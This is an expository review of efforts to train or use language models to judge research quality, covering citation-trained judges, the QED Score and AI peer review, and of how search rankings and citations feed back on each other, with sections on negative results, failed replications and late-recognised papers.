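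The judge had not simply memorised citation counts, since training raised its accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4% on 194 pairs of papers that appeared after the release of Qwen3-30B. But the team counted citations for the 2025 papers in July 2026, when the oldest had been out for less than 19 months. The test therefore covers only the first year or so of impact, which is defined over all future years.

The tests also left out close calls. In the main test, one paper in each pair had at least twice as many citations as the other and led by at least 32. A reader ranking fifty decent papers faces mostly close calls, and the judge would probably do worse on those.

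### The case for citations, and what the other tests add

Tong and colleagues argue that citations express the judgement of a whole community. They appeal to David Hume, who thought that the joint verdict of qualified judges could provide a standard of taste. Citations do combine the choices of many qualified people, but Hume also wanted his judges to be free of prejudice. Scientists often cite a paper because others have cited it or because they used its dataset.

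The team acknowledges that citations are imperfect feedback, that some papers become influential only after years of neglect, and that the controls cannot remove every bias. They also say that such systems should assist human judgement and not replace it.

The strongest argument for these models is that one trained only on citations also predicted reviewers' scores and online attention. The three measures may agree because they all reflect quality, or because they share a bias. Suppose reviewers, journalists and other scientists all like fashionable topics and confident abstracts. A model that learned to recognise only those two things would do well on all three measures but could rank a badly designed study above a careful one.

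The team tested the simplest versions of this explanation. One test used 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist. Another used 245 pairs in which the two papers had similar embeddings, and so were on related topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the judge cannot have relied only on well-known authors or broad topics. It could still have relied on narrower fashions or style.

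The test on reviewers' scores is some evidence that the judge's ratings reflect quality, because reviewers read the whole paper. It compared papers from roughly the top and bottom tenth of ICLR submissions, whose scores typically differed by about six points on a ten-point scale. The judge can apparently often recognise a very weak paper from its abstract, but this test doesn't show whether the judge can distinguish a good paper from an excellent one. The attention test is even weaker evidence, since people share papers online for many reasons.

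A better test would use an outcome that popularity can't easily affect, such as whether another laboratory gets the same result. Without such a test, the evidence supports calling Scientific Judge a good predictor of how well papers will be received, but preferring those papers is a separate choice.

### Rewarding ideas for predicted citations

Tong and colleagues used a version of the judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which proposes research ideas. Scientific Thinker is given the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes eight ideas for follow-up work. The judge compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. Training on 4,000 such papers taught the model to propose ideas that the judge predicts will attract citations.

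Three leading language models then compared the trained model's ideas with those of the same model before training. They were prompted to pick the idea that would have more citations, and by majority vote they picked the trained model's idea 81.5% of the time, so this is more evidence about predicted popularity. A version that learned from an untrained judge won 73.0% of the time, which means much of the improvement did not depend on learning from citations.

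The team acknowledges that nobody carried out any of the ideas and suggests testing some of them. If many laboratories used such a tool, they might all pursue the ideas that one model predicted would be popular. A proposal that few people would cite at first would lose its comparisons with other proposals, however good it was.

### One researcher's taste

A model can also learn one person's standard. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the assessment of a research proposal from the value someone places on it. The system first scores each proposal on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. These scores are the same for everyone. A weighted sum then turns the differences between two proposals' scores into a preference, using different weights for each researcher.

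The weights start at values that fit the wider community's preferences, then change as the researcher chooses between pairs of proposals. The system can also add conditional rules to represent preferences that fixed weights cannot. For example, it might learn that someone values novelty only when the proposal includes a convincing experiment.

Seven researchers in quantum algorithms made 15 comparisons each. They sometimes had opposite preferences about the same two proposals, particularly when each was better on different criteria, and the system could reproduce these disagreements. This is direct evidence that competent people in one narrow field weigh the same merits differently. A model trained on the whole community's choices would average their preferences and might match none of them well.

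The personal rankings also put proposals near the top that users later inspected or developed. That makes the tool useful for exploring ideas, although people may just inspect what they already like. Personal weights don't remove the community's influence. Fan and colleagues use evidence that emerged after a proposal, which can include citations and reviews, to improve the instructions for scoring it. With only 15 comparisons, the rankings for a person with very unusual taste may also stay close to the community's.

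### The decisions of journals

Models can also be trained to predict decisions that editors have already made. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) describes models that learn from journals' choices of papers and from how a field ranks its journals. The reasoning is that a single reviewer is unreliable, but thousands of judgements over decades sort papers into fairly consistent tiers.

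Combining many judgements cancels out errors that differ from one reviewer to the next, but not errors that reviewers share. If the leading journals in a discipline have long undervalued studies of small countries, a model trained on their decisions will probably undervalue those studies too.

Training directly on the outcomes worked better than rewarding the model for reasoning its way to the right answer. The reverse is usually true for problems with checkable answers. Training on outcomes may also make the model's standard harder to examine, because a model that gives only a verdict gives an author no reasoning to dispute.

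### ChatGPT and the UK's research assessment

Some researchers use ChatGPT, with no special training, to score papers and compare its scores with official grades from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of university research. The REF helps decide how the government shares out funding, and its panels grade work from one to four stars for originality, significance and rigour. Researchers have found that ChatGPT can estimate these grades from a title and abstract about as well as from the full paper. A score based only on the title and abstract depends on how authors describe their work.

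Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, studied 99,245 articles from the 2021 assessment. They compiled 282 three-word phrases that claim novelty, such as "a novel approach", and found at least one in 17.5% of abstracts. ChatGPT's average scores for these abstracts were 0.08 to 0.11 points higher on the four-point scale in all four broad subject groups.

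Most of the difference came from originality. In health and life sciences, abstracts with a novelty phrase scored 0.116 points higher for originality, 0.023 higher for significance and 0.002 higher for rigour. The difference was largest for originality in 30 of the 34 subject areas, and the four exceptions were arts and humanities subjects with very few such phrases. Abstracts that claimed novelty in two or more ways scored highest.

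This could happen because ChatGPT rewards the phrases or because original papers use them truthfully. Kousha and Thelwall say their results cannot separate these explanations. They also compared each article's ChatGPT rank with its REF rank and found that abstracts claiming novelty did relatively better with ChatGPT in 33 of the 34 subject areas.

The second comparison is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the REF deleted the grades of individual articles and the study had to use each department's average grade instead. Suppose a department has an original paper that deserves four stars and a routine one that deserves two, giving an average of three. A scorer that graded both papers correctly would put the original paper above the average and the routine one below it. If only the original paper claimed to be new, the scorer would appear to favour novelty claims.

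### The QED score

In June 2026, QED Science (2026) released "The 1%", a list of the 574 highest-scoring of 57,455 life-science preprints posted on bioRxiv over a year. To produce its QED Score, the company removes the authors' names and institutions from each manuscript, and several language models then assess the manuscript for originality and validity. The company calls the score a "validated metric" and validated it mostly by comparing it with journal rank, a measure of how heavily other journals cite a journal's articles.

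Soon after the launch, A. Sina Booeshaghi, a researcher at Berkeley, examined the company's three validation studies. *Does your paper really suck?* (Booeshaghi, 2026) reports that the first study used 975 papers that experts had labelled limited, satisfactory or strong. It measured the probability that a score would rank a random paper from the better group above a random paper from the worse one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. QED scored 0.863 at separating limited papers from the rest, and journal rank scored 0.804. At separating strong papers from the rest, QED scored 0.782 and journal rank scored 0.774.

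QED therefore did better than journal rank mainly at spotting weak papers. Its advantage was only 0.008 at telling the best papers from good ones, which is what a list of the top 1% depends on. Booeshaghi also objects that the company did not release the data, say whether the experts knew the papers' authors and journals, or rule out that the language models had seen the papers in training.

The second study compared the scores of 2,879 preprints with the rank of the journals that later published them. The correlation was 0.63 overall and ranged from 0.39 in systems biology to 0.78 in genetics. The company explained the weaker results by calling journal rank a noisy measure of quality. Booeshaghi replies that if the measure is that poor, agreement with it cannot validate the score. This is slightly overstated, because two imperfect measures of quality should still be correlated. But they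 would also be correlated if both favoured fashionable topics or expensive methods, a problem that Scientific Judge shares.

In the third study, 15 experts judged the 100 pairs of papers on which QED and journal rank disagreed most. The company reported only the 70 pairs with a confident judgement and did not explain what counted as confident. It says the experts sided with QED in 75% of decisive cases, while *Can AI Judge Study Quality?* (Spichak, 2026) gives the figure as more than 64% of the 70. Both figures would be right if the experts chose the paper QED ranked higher in 45 pairs, the other paper in 15 and neither in ten. They would then have clearly sided with QED in 45 of the original 100 pairs.

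Booeshaghi also found that few papers on the list had authors in Africa or South America. The company's website labels a paper as African if at least one author has an African affiliation. Only three papers in the top 1% had this label, compared with 933 in the rest, and none of the three came mainly from African institutions. If African papers had reached the top 1% as often as others, there would have been about ten. South America had 11 papers in the top 1%, compared with a proportionate share of about 23.

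Blekhman, in *My Peer Review of The 1%*, counted the institutions on the list and found Harvard, Stanford, MIT and other famous ones at the top. A manuscript still carries signs of where it came from after the names are removed. For example, a paper that used an expensive microscope and thousands of mice probably came from a rich laboratory. Blekhman also doubts that neuroscience and plant biology papers belong on one scale, and worries that hiring committees will use the score as a filter.

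Oded Rechavi, QED's co-founder, answered some of these criticisms in Spichak's article. He called the correlation with journals decent and informative, though flawed, and said the code is proprietary. He argued that prestigious institutions have more money and more established researchers, so they are more likely to produce high-quality science. He admitted that the ranking was "provocative" and "not the best way to do it".

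Rechavi may be right about institutions, since unequal shares do not prove bias. Nobody knows what the shares would be under a perfect measure of quality. However, this reply makes it harder to present the list as an alternative to judging work by prestige. The company's figures do include some less obvious successes. For example, 9 of the 32 papers supported by the small Mathers Foundation (28%) made the list, compared with 2% of those supported by the US National Institutes of Health. The evidence suggests that the score can help find weak manuscripts, but it doesn't justify treating the top 1% as the best work in biology.

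### Whether wording can raise a score

Unlike the REF study, experiments can test whether wording causes higher scores. Kousha and Thelwall summarise several in which researchers changed how a paper was written but not its methods or results. Yang and colleagues studied more than 500 preprints and found that changes to presentation alone raised AI review scores. In another experiment, researchers rewrote 120 conference submissions to make their claims of novelty either more assertive or more cautious. Five language models generally scored the assertive versions higher than the originals and the cautious versions lower, although the effect varied between models.

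The penalty for caution is especially worrying because a scientist who accurately describes the limits of a finding could rank below one who exaggerates. Human reviewers probably respond to confident writing too, so the size of the problem depends on how much more strongly the models respond to it. Most of these experiments used machine learning papers, and the effects could be smaller in other fields.

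Models may respond to claims of novelty more readily than to novelty itself. Kousha and Thelwall describe a study of 139 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. People were more likely to fund proposals that human reviewers rated as more novel, but ChatGPT-4o was no more likely to choose them. This is one small study of an old model. In other tests, ChatGPT's quality reports on retracted articles did not mention the retractions or the problems behind them.

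### When AI reviews beat expert reviews

The best evidence on the other side comes from a Harvard study, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), which compared AI and human reviews of 124 unpublished papers. The 134 human reviews came from a service that pays outside experts for constructive advice on drafts. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the same papers twice, once with the instructions given to the human reviewers and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search.

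*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) used GPT-5.5, made by a different company from Claude, to judge pairs of reviews. GPT-5.5 compared each pair overall, scored both reviews from 0 to 10, and compared them in up to seven areas: theory and idea, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. A review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it whichever order the two were shown in. The AI reviews won almost every overall comparison. In a check where GPT-5.5 could also read the paper, they won at least 132 of 134.

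A model might prefer text written by another model, so the team rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage. Three former journal editors also compared ten pairs of reviews, without knowing that one in each pair came from a model, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources.

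Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, relays several objections: few of the papers were qualitative, a language model had generated the areas for comparison, and the editors may not have been experts on the papers' topics. These are reasons for caution about generalizing the result, but they seem unlikely to explain such a lopsided outcome. Erz accepts that language models are excellent at reviewing papers.

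For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 individual criticisms that AI and human reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer of each paper, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. Criticisms overlapped 21% of the time between two AI reviewers, compared with 3% between two people, so adding a second AI reviewer brings in fewer new points than adding a second person.

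Neither study tested whether a model can rank papers by importance. King and Worthington compared advice given to authors, but did not measure whether it improved the papers. A reviewer can find every flaw in a paper without knowing how much it matters, so the Harvard result is compatible with the experiments on wording. The same model might notice that a sample is too small and still score a bolder abstract higher. Turner holds that deciding whether a sound paper is important enough for a journal means judging what a field should read, and that an accountable person should make that judgement.

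### Writing for the score

Once a score affects careers, authors have a reason to raise it. Sometimes this improves the research. Spichak describes how an AI review tool found a gap in a manuscript by the biologist Christian Rudolph and suggested further experiments. Rudolph did them and says they improved the final paper. But authors can rewrite an abstract in minutes, while new experiments take months, so a score that responds to both will mostly encourage rewriting.

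Small gains matter most near a cutoff. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a list includes the top 1%. If an author can raise a paper's score by a fifth of a standard deviation by rewording the abstract, an average author's chance of making the list rises from 1% to about 1.7%. Others then have a reason to do the same. If everyone gains equally, the ranking returns to where it started, but the abstracts are more exaggerated. If only some authors do it, those who describe their work modestly fall behind.

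When authors write to raise their scores, the scores also become less accurate. Developers validate a model on papers that were not written with it in mind, in which a claim to be first may have been a fairly reliable sign of originality. Once authors adapt, the same claim carries less information, so the old accuracy figures no longer apply. Developers would have to keep testing the model on new papers against a measure that authors cannot change by rewording, such as the judgement of experts who have checked the methods.

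King and Worthington propose that journals publish an official prompt for AI reviews. As Turner describes the plan, authors would submit the resulting review with a letter explaining where they disagree, and the editor could run a second review with a private prompt. The public prompt would be open to the kind of criticism Longino asks for, and authors would find it harder to tailor their papers to the private one.

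## How rankings and citations reinforce each other

A paper can also rise in a ranking without anyone rewriting it. When a search engine moves a paper up, more people see it, some read it, and a few cite it. If the search engine counts citations, the paper then moves up again. Researchers have mostly tested these links separately, and there is good evidence that position alone can increase a paper's readership and citations.

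The strength of this feedback depends on how many further citations each extra citation leads to. Suppose a paper gets ten extra citations by luck, and every ten extra citations improve its rank enough to bring three more. Those three bring 0.9 more, and so on, for a total of 10 / (1 − 0.3), or about 14 extra citations. If every ten brought ten more, the paper's lead would keep growing until there were no new readers left to cite it.

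### How luck can make a paper famous

In 1976 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price published a model of how papers collect citations. Each new paper cites m earlier papers on average. The chance that a given citation goes to a particular paper is proportional to k + 1, where k is the number of citations that paper already has. Adding 1 to k makes it possible for uncited papers to receive citations.

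If each paper in the model cites m others, then in the long run the share of papers with at least k citations falls roughly in proportion to 1/k^(1 + 1/m) when k is large. When m is ten, the average paper also receives ten citations, but about 52% of papers have none and about one in 150 has 100 or more. All papers in the model are equally good, so these differences come from luck and age. Older papers have had longer to collect citations and started with fewer competitors.

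Real citation counts are also very uneven. That fits Price's model, but it could also be because a few papers are far better than the rest.

In the simplest case, two equally good papers start with one citation each, and each new citation goes to one of them with probability proportional to its current count. Paper A gets the first new citation with probability 1/2. If it does, it has two of the three citations, so it gets the second new one with probability 2/3. The probability that it gets both is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Paper B has the same chance of getting both, so the probability that each paper gets one is also 1/3.

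The same pattern holds for any number of new citations, n. Each sequence in which A receives j of them has probability j!(n − j)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(j!(n − j)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives a probability of 1/(n + 1) for every j, so A's final share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. It ends above 90% in a tenth of histories and below 10% in another tenth, so one of the two papers receives over 90% of the citations in a fifth of histories.

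If each citation were an independent coin toss, A's share after 1,000 citations would almost always be between 45% and 55%. With the feedback loop, early luck matters most. The first new citation moves A's share from 50% to 67% or 33%, but once the papers have 1,000 citations in total, the next one moves it by at most 0.1 percentage points. Someone who saw only the final counts would probably conclude that the more cited paper was better.

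### The value of first place

arXiv's daily lists of new papers provided an early test of whether position matters. From 2002 to 2004, its astrophysics list had about 30 papers each weekday, with full abstracts, so readers could see only the first two without scrolling. The order followed the time of submission and lasted a single day. Later searches showed no trace of it.

Many authors submitted just after the 4 p.m. deadline to be listed first the next day. Their papers received a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for the others, but they may have been better papers. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) therefore looked separately at papers that were submitted later (in astrophysics, more than 30 minutes after the deadline) and reached the top only because few others had arrived before them.

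A weekly email from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, allowed a cleaner test. It listed about 20 new working papers and went to more than 23,000 subscribers. The order depended on when papers arrived and how long staff took to check them, so authors could hardly predict it. In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues compared papers that appeared in the same email.

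| List | Extra downloads in first place | Extra citations in first place |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, astrophysics | 53% | 44% |
| arXiv, high-energy physics theory | 44% | 38% |
| arXiv, high-energy physics phenomenology | 46% | 71% |
| NBER emails | 30% | 27% |

The arXiv rows cover only papers that came first by accident. They compare median citation counts, which are small. For example, the 38% in high-energy theory is the difference between 11 citations and 8. Only 147 astrophysics papers came first by accident, so combining the first three places gives a firmer result for that field. The median for those places was 12 citations, compared with 9 for places 10 to 40.

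The NBER citation figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 52%. The effect on views was much clearer, and it was only slightly weaker among subscribers with university addresses, so inattentive non-academic readers do not explain it. It also seemed larger in longer lists. NBER has since randomised the order.

Being listed last can also help a paper. *Last but not Least* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2010) found that in the two high-energy physics fields, papers near the end of the list got almost as large a boost in readers and citations as those near the top. In the NBER emails, the last paper got more views and downloads but no clear increase in citations. Readers seem to notice whatever is prominent, which is usually but not always the top of the list.

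These two lists isolate the effect of position unusually well because the papers were new and had few or no citations to influence readers. The effect in a search engine could be larger because a paper may keep its position for years, or smaller because someone with a specific question may look further down the list.

### From readers to citations, and back to rank

More readers don't always bring more citations. Haque and Ginsparg describe a trial in which 11 journals made randomly chosen articles free to read. These articles got more full-text downloads but were no more likely to be cited a year later. A year is a short time to write and publish a paper, and many of the extra readers may not have been researchers.

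Journal articles that newspapers covered tended to receive more citations, but newspapers might have picked the best ones. During a strike, one newspaper kept a record of the stories it would have run. The research in those stories did not get the same boost in citations, which suggests that publicity caused at least part of the increase. Publicity probably increases citations only if it reaches people who write papers on the subject, as a listing in their own field does.

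Some operators disclose that citations affect rank, so no experiment is needed to establish that link. Semantic Scholar's 2020 ranker and Keenious both used citation counts. PubMed's ranker uses past usage, which can create a similar feedback loop. Outsiders usually can't tell how many places a given number of citations moves a paper up the ranking.

### Eight histories of the same songs

Citations can also influence readers directly, by showing them what others thought worth citing. This is hard to test with papers because we can't observe how the same paper would have fared with a different citation history. In 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts avoided this problem by studying music instead, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*.

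The team recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The team randomly divided the others into eight "worlds" and also showed them how many earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero.

In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular ones less popular than in the group without counts. The same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Since every world had the same songs and kinds of listener, much of a song's success depended on which songs people happened to download early on.

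The first version of the experiment displayed the songs in a grid in random order, while the second listed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Success was more unequal and harder to predict in the second version. This is fairly direct evidence that sorting by popularity strengthens the loop, although the change of layout may have contributed.

Quality, measured by a song's popularity in the group without counts, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 people, reversed the popularity chart. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered.

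The size of these effects doesn't carry over to science. Researchers know far more about their subject than teenagers know about an unknown band, and they often need a particular result, however popular it is. But they also have far more than 48 papers to choose from, and reading a paper takes longer than listening to a song.

### When the loop helps

Ranking papers by citations can help readers by combining many people's judgements. Suppose each reader who compares two papers has a 60% chance of picking the better one. If 101 readers judge independently and each cites the paper they prefer, the better paper will have more citations about 98% of the time. The citation count is then much more reliable than any one reader's judgement, and sorting by it saves the next reader some work.

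When a paper's position affects how often it is cited, a better paper can remain stuck behind a weaker one. Suppose a search engine always puts the more cited of two papers first, and the better paper gets 80% of their new citations when it is first but only 40% when it is second. If the weaker paper gets five citations ahead by luck, the probability that the better paper ever draws level is only (0.4/0.6)⁵, or about 13%. If the better paper got 55% of new citations when it was second, it would be certain to catch up eventually.

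A loop therefore corrects its mistakes if a better paper can attract more citations from a worse position. As a very rough guide, if first place is worth 27% more citations, as in the NBER emails, a paper in second place would need to attract over 27% more citations on its merits to overtake the leader. Papers that differ greatly in quality would usually end up in the right order, but papers of similar quality could easily end up in the wrong one. The songs showed a similar pattern.

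The feedback loop between rankings and citations also adds evidence only about the qualities that readers respond to. If readers can recognise a useful dataset but not a flawed statistical method, further citations will not push the flawed papers down. The ranking could then become very stable without becoming a better guide to rigour.

### Whether online search narrowed science

If rankings and citations strongly reinforce each other, moving the literature online should have concentrated citations on fewer papers. *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (Evans, 2008) reported that it did. The study used a database of 34 million articles and tracked how citations changed within each journal and subfield as more back issues went online.

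Evans's model predicts that putting five more years of a typical journal's issues online, both free and through commercial services, would cut the number of its articles cited in a year from about 600 to 200. Ten more years of commercial availability would raise the concentration of citations within a journal by nearly 20%. Citations also shifted towards newer work. Evans suggested that people browsing on paper come across marginal and older articles, while people who search and follow links quickly find what everyone else is citing.

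This explanation is plausible, but the study measured whether articles were online, not how they were ranked. The Scholarly Kitchen (2008), a blog about academic publishing, argued that the cause was the tools that came with online access, such as links to related articles and sorting by relevance or citations, rather than access itself. Evans's data cannot separate the effect of access from the effect of these tools.

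In *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008) found the opposite trend. In medicine, the most cited 24% of papers from 1990 received 80% of the citations made within about two years, while for papers from 2005, the most cited 33% received that share. Citations also became less concentrated in the natural and social sciences over this period, but the humanities showed no clear trend. They concluded that Evans's effect was either marginal or an artefact.

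Larivière and colleagues have strong evidence on the overall trend, but it doesn't refute Evans directly. Evans also found that researchers cited more distinct articles every year, and argued that the number would have grown faster if journals had stayed on paper. Larivière and colleagues acknowledged that they had no data on online availability, so they could not test that claim.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers treat uncited papers. Suppose four papers have 10, 10, 0 and 0 citations, and the two uncited papers later get one citation each. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all shares are equal, falls from 0.50 to 0.41. If the calculation includes only cited papers, it rises from 0 to 0.41, because the only two papers counted at first had the same number of citations.

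Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, found this effect in real data from 1980 to 2020. Concentration fell by 5% to 8% when they included uncited papers, but rose by 4% to 7% when they left these papers out and counted the references made each year. Including uncited papers seems better for judging whether researchers neglect less work than they used to, since leaving them out shows only how researchers divide their attention among the papers they do cite.

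Google Scholar's own team also disagreed with Evans. In *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2014), Verstak, Acharya and colleagues found that 36% of citations in 2013 went to articles at least ten years old, up from about 28% in 1990. The rise was twice as large after 2002, when search by relevance was replacing lists that showed the newest articles first. The team's *Rise of the Rest* (2014) reports that articles outside the elite journals received 47% of citations in 2013, up from 27% in 1995.

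The second result is good evidence against the idea that a few top journals were coming to dominate. But neither study isolates the effect of ranking, because digitisation, the number of journals and reading habits were all changing at once. Google also had an interest in showing that its product helped.

The loop between rankings and citations could even help explain why old papers are being cited more. *Back to the past* (2016) suggests that Google Scholar caused part of the increase, because it favours highly cited documents, which tend to be older, and readers rarely look past the first page of results. This is a hypothesis, but it illustrates how citations to older work can increase while still concentrating on the most famous papers.

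### Large fields and AI methods

As a field grows, its best-known papers may gain a greater advantage. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field published more papers in a year, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already highly cited, and the list of its most cited papers changed less. Chu and Evans argued that overloaded readers fall back on well-known work. Their study compares fields of different sizes, so it does not isolate the effect of ranking, but it suggests that a growing number of new papers could strengthen the loop between rankings and citations.

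Hao, Xu and colleagues found a different kind of narrowing when they studied the use of AI methods in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, *Nature*, 2026). They had a language model identify the papers that used AI methods from their titles and abstracts. It found about 311,000, with methods ranging from older statistical techniques to neural networks and language models.

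The team measured the range of topics by turning each paper into an embedding, drawing random samples, and finding the distance from each sample's centre to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for other papers. Citations to the AI papers were also more concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754 against 0.690 for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

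The 4.63% gap is modest, though it appeared in all six sciences. The embeddings came from a newer version of SPECTER, so the distances partly reflect who cites whom. Hao and colleagues think the most likely cause is that AI methods work best where data are plentiful, which draws researchers to the same topics. They acknowledge that they could not fully establish causation.

The study is sometimes relevant to arguments about AI search, but it doesn't test AI search. A biologist would count as an AI user for classifying cells with a neural network, but not for finding every paper through a chatbot.

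*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more favourable, reporting that research using AI scores higher on two measures of novelty and receives more citations in both the short and long term. Both studies could be right, because individual papers could combine ideas in new ways while the papers as a group cover fewer topics. This study also looked at AI used to do research, not AI used to rank it.

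### Language models in the loop

Language models could strengthen the loop by choosing references, since they favour highly cited papers even more than human authors do. If researchers accept their suggestions, the same papers gain more citations, and later models learn from the new reference lists.

The twelve-round experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues left out the feedback from citations to exposure. The arXiv and NBER studies also left it out. They tracked how a paper's position in a list affected its citations, but each list appeared only once, so the extra citations could not improve the paper's position. The music experiment included this kind of feedback, but it studied songs rather than papers.

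None of these studies measured the whole loop for scientific papers, with or without AI. A search engine could try to measure it by giving half of its users a ranking that ignores citations. But both groups would read and cite the same literature, so citations from one group would change the counts that the other group saw, and the experiment would underestimate the ranking's effect. A better experiment would randomly assign whole topics that rarely cite each other to one ranking or the other, then compare how concentrated their citations were after several years.

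## What happens to dissenting, negative and overlooked findings

The feedback between rankings and citations does the most harm to papers that start with few citations for reasons other than poor quality. Four kinds of work are often in this position: negative results, critiques and failed replications, papers that challenge a dominant theory, and papers that other scientists take up only decades later. Researchers have measured in some detail how people cite such work. There is much less evidence about how AI tools treat it, and much of that evidence concerns retracted papers.

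### Negative results

A negative result is a finding that an expected effect did not appear, and many are never published. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* describes what happened to antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Of 38 positive trials, 37 were published as positive. Of 24 negative trials, three were published as negative, five were reframed and published as positive, and 16 were not published. As a result, 42 of the 45 published trials (93%) were reported as positive, while only 38 of all 62 trials (61%) were positive.

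Published negative results get fewer citations than positive ones. In a 2017 meta-analysis, *Scientific citations favor positive results*, Duyx and colleagues found that papers with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as other papers, and papers whose authors said they had confirmed their hypothesis received 2.7 times as many. Journals may explain part of the gap, because positive results also tended to appear in journals with higher impact factors.

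*Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* found a similar pattern in research on bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics. Authors were about 1.5 times as likely to cite a study that reported harm as one that did not, even after adjustment for study design. There was little sign that they preferred studies that agreed with their own results. The odds ratio for that preference was 1.06, where 1 means no preference, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.42. In this field, at least, authors seem to favour positive findings regardless of their own results.

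### Critiques and failed replications

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, used data from three large replication projects, which repeated published studies to see whether their results held. According to *Pandora's Box*, 39% of the psychology studies replicated, as did 61% of 18 economics studies and 62% of 21 studies from *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated, and the gap did not change after the failures became public. Only 12% of the later citations to the failed papers acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards to results they find interesting.

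Other studies suggest a milder problem. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that citations in psychology do not predict replicability. In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated an average citation decline of 14% over 14 years, with the effect growing over time. Its larger sample probably makes this the better evidence on whether citations fall after a failed replication. But a paper on course for 200 more citations would still get about 172, so its place in a ranking by citation count would barely change.

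### Evidence against a dominant theory

The best-known case study of how citation patterns can hide contrary evidence is *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), by the neurologist Steven Greenberg. It traced the claim that a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease also damages muscle in people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. Greenberg mapped 242 papers on the claim and the 675 citations between them that addressed it. Four early papers had data supporting the claim, and six had data that weakened or refuted it. The four supporting papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this early evidence, or about 50 each, compared with about two each for the other six.

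Papers without new data then repeated the claim, and some authors cited a hypothesis as though it were fact. *Micropublications*, a proposal for publishing claims in a form that lets software trace them to their evidence, credits Greenberg with showing that citation distortion is common. Greenberg examined only one claim, which shows how far distortion can go in a small field but not how common it is.

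Dissenting findings can be overlooked without anyone suppressing them. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, Dorothy Bishop recalls citing three twin studies that agreed when she gave talks on the genetics of children's language problems. For a year or two she failed to mention a fourth that disagreed, although she had worked with its authors and knew the findings well.

### Papers recognised decades late

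Researchers call a paper that goes unnoticed for years and then becomes popular a *sleeping beauty*. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for them among 22 million papers. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its year of publication to its citations in its peak year, then measure how far the paper fell below that line on the way. Their "beauty coefficient" is

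B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ),

where cₜ is the number of citations in year t, ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs from publication to the peak.

Suppose a paper gets no citations for ten years and then peaks at 20 in year ten. The line rises by two a year, so B is 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90. If the paper had received five citations in each of years one to nine, B would be 9, and if its citations had grown by two every year, B would be 0.

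Some of the highest scores belong to papers that were rarely cited for most of a century. Citations to a 1906 chemistry paper on adsorption took off only in 2002. Those to the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics took off in 1994, despite its famous authors. Ke and colleagues also reassigned the citations in physics using a rule like Price's, under which papers attract citations in proportion to those they already have. The simulated papers had a much smaller range of scores, which suggests that something other than accumulated popularity brought the real ones to attention. Often, researchers in another discipline had taken up the work. For about 80% of the top 1,000 papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own field.

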